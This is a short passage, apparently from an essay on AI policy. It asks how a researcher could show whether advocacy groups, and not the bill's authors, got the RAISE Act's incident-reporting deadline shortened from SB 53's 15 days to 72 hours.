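The 72-hour reporting deadline in the RAISE Act is a promising case because the first kind of evidence partly exists. The governor's opening text was almost identical to SB 53, which gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, but the final law gives them 72 hours. Someone evidently got the deadline shortened during the negotiations. The obvious candidates are the bill's authors, whose own June version had 72 hours. To credit Encode or the Secure AI Project, a researcher would need to show that the bill's authors were ready to accept 15 days until one of these groups persuaded them to insist on 72 hours. The researcher could ask the governor's negotiators, who may remember who refused to give way, and why.
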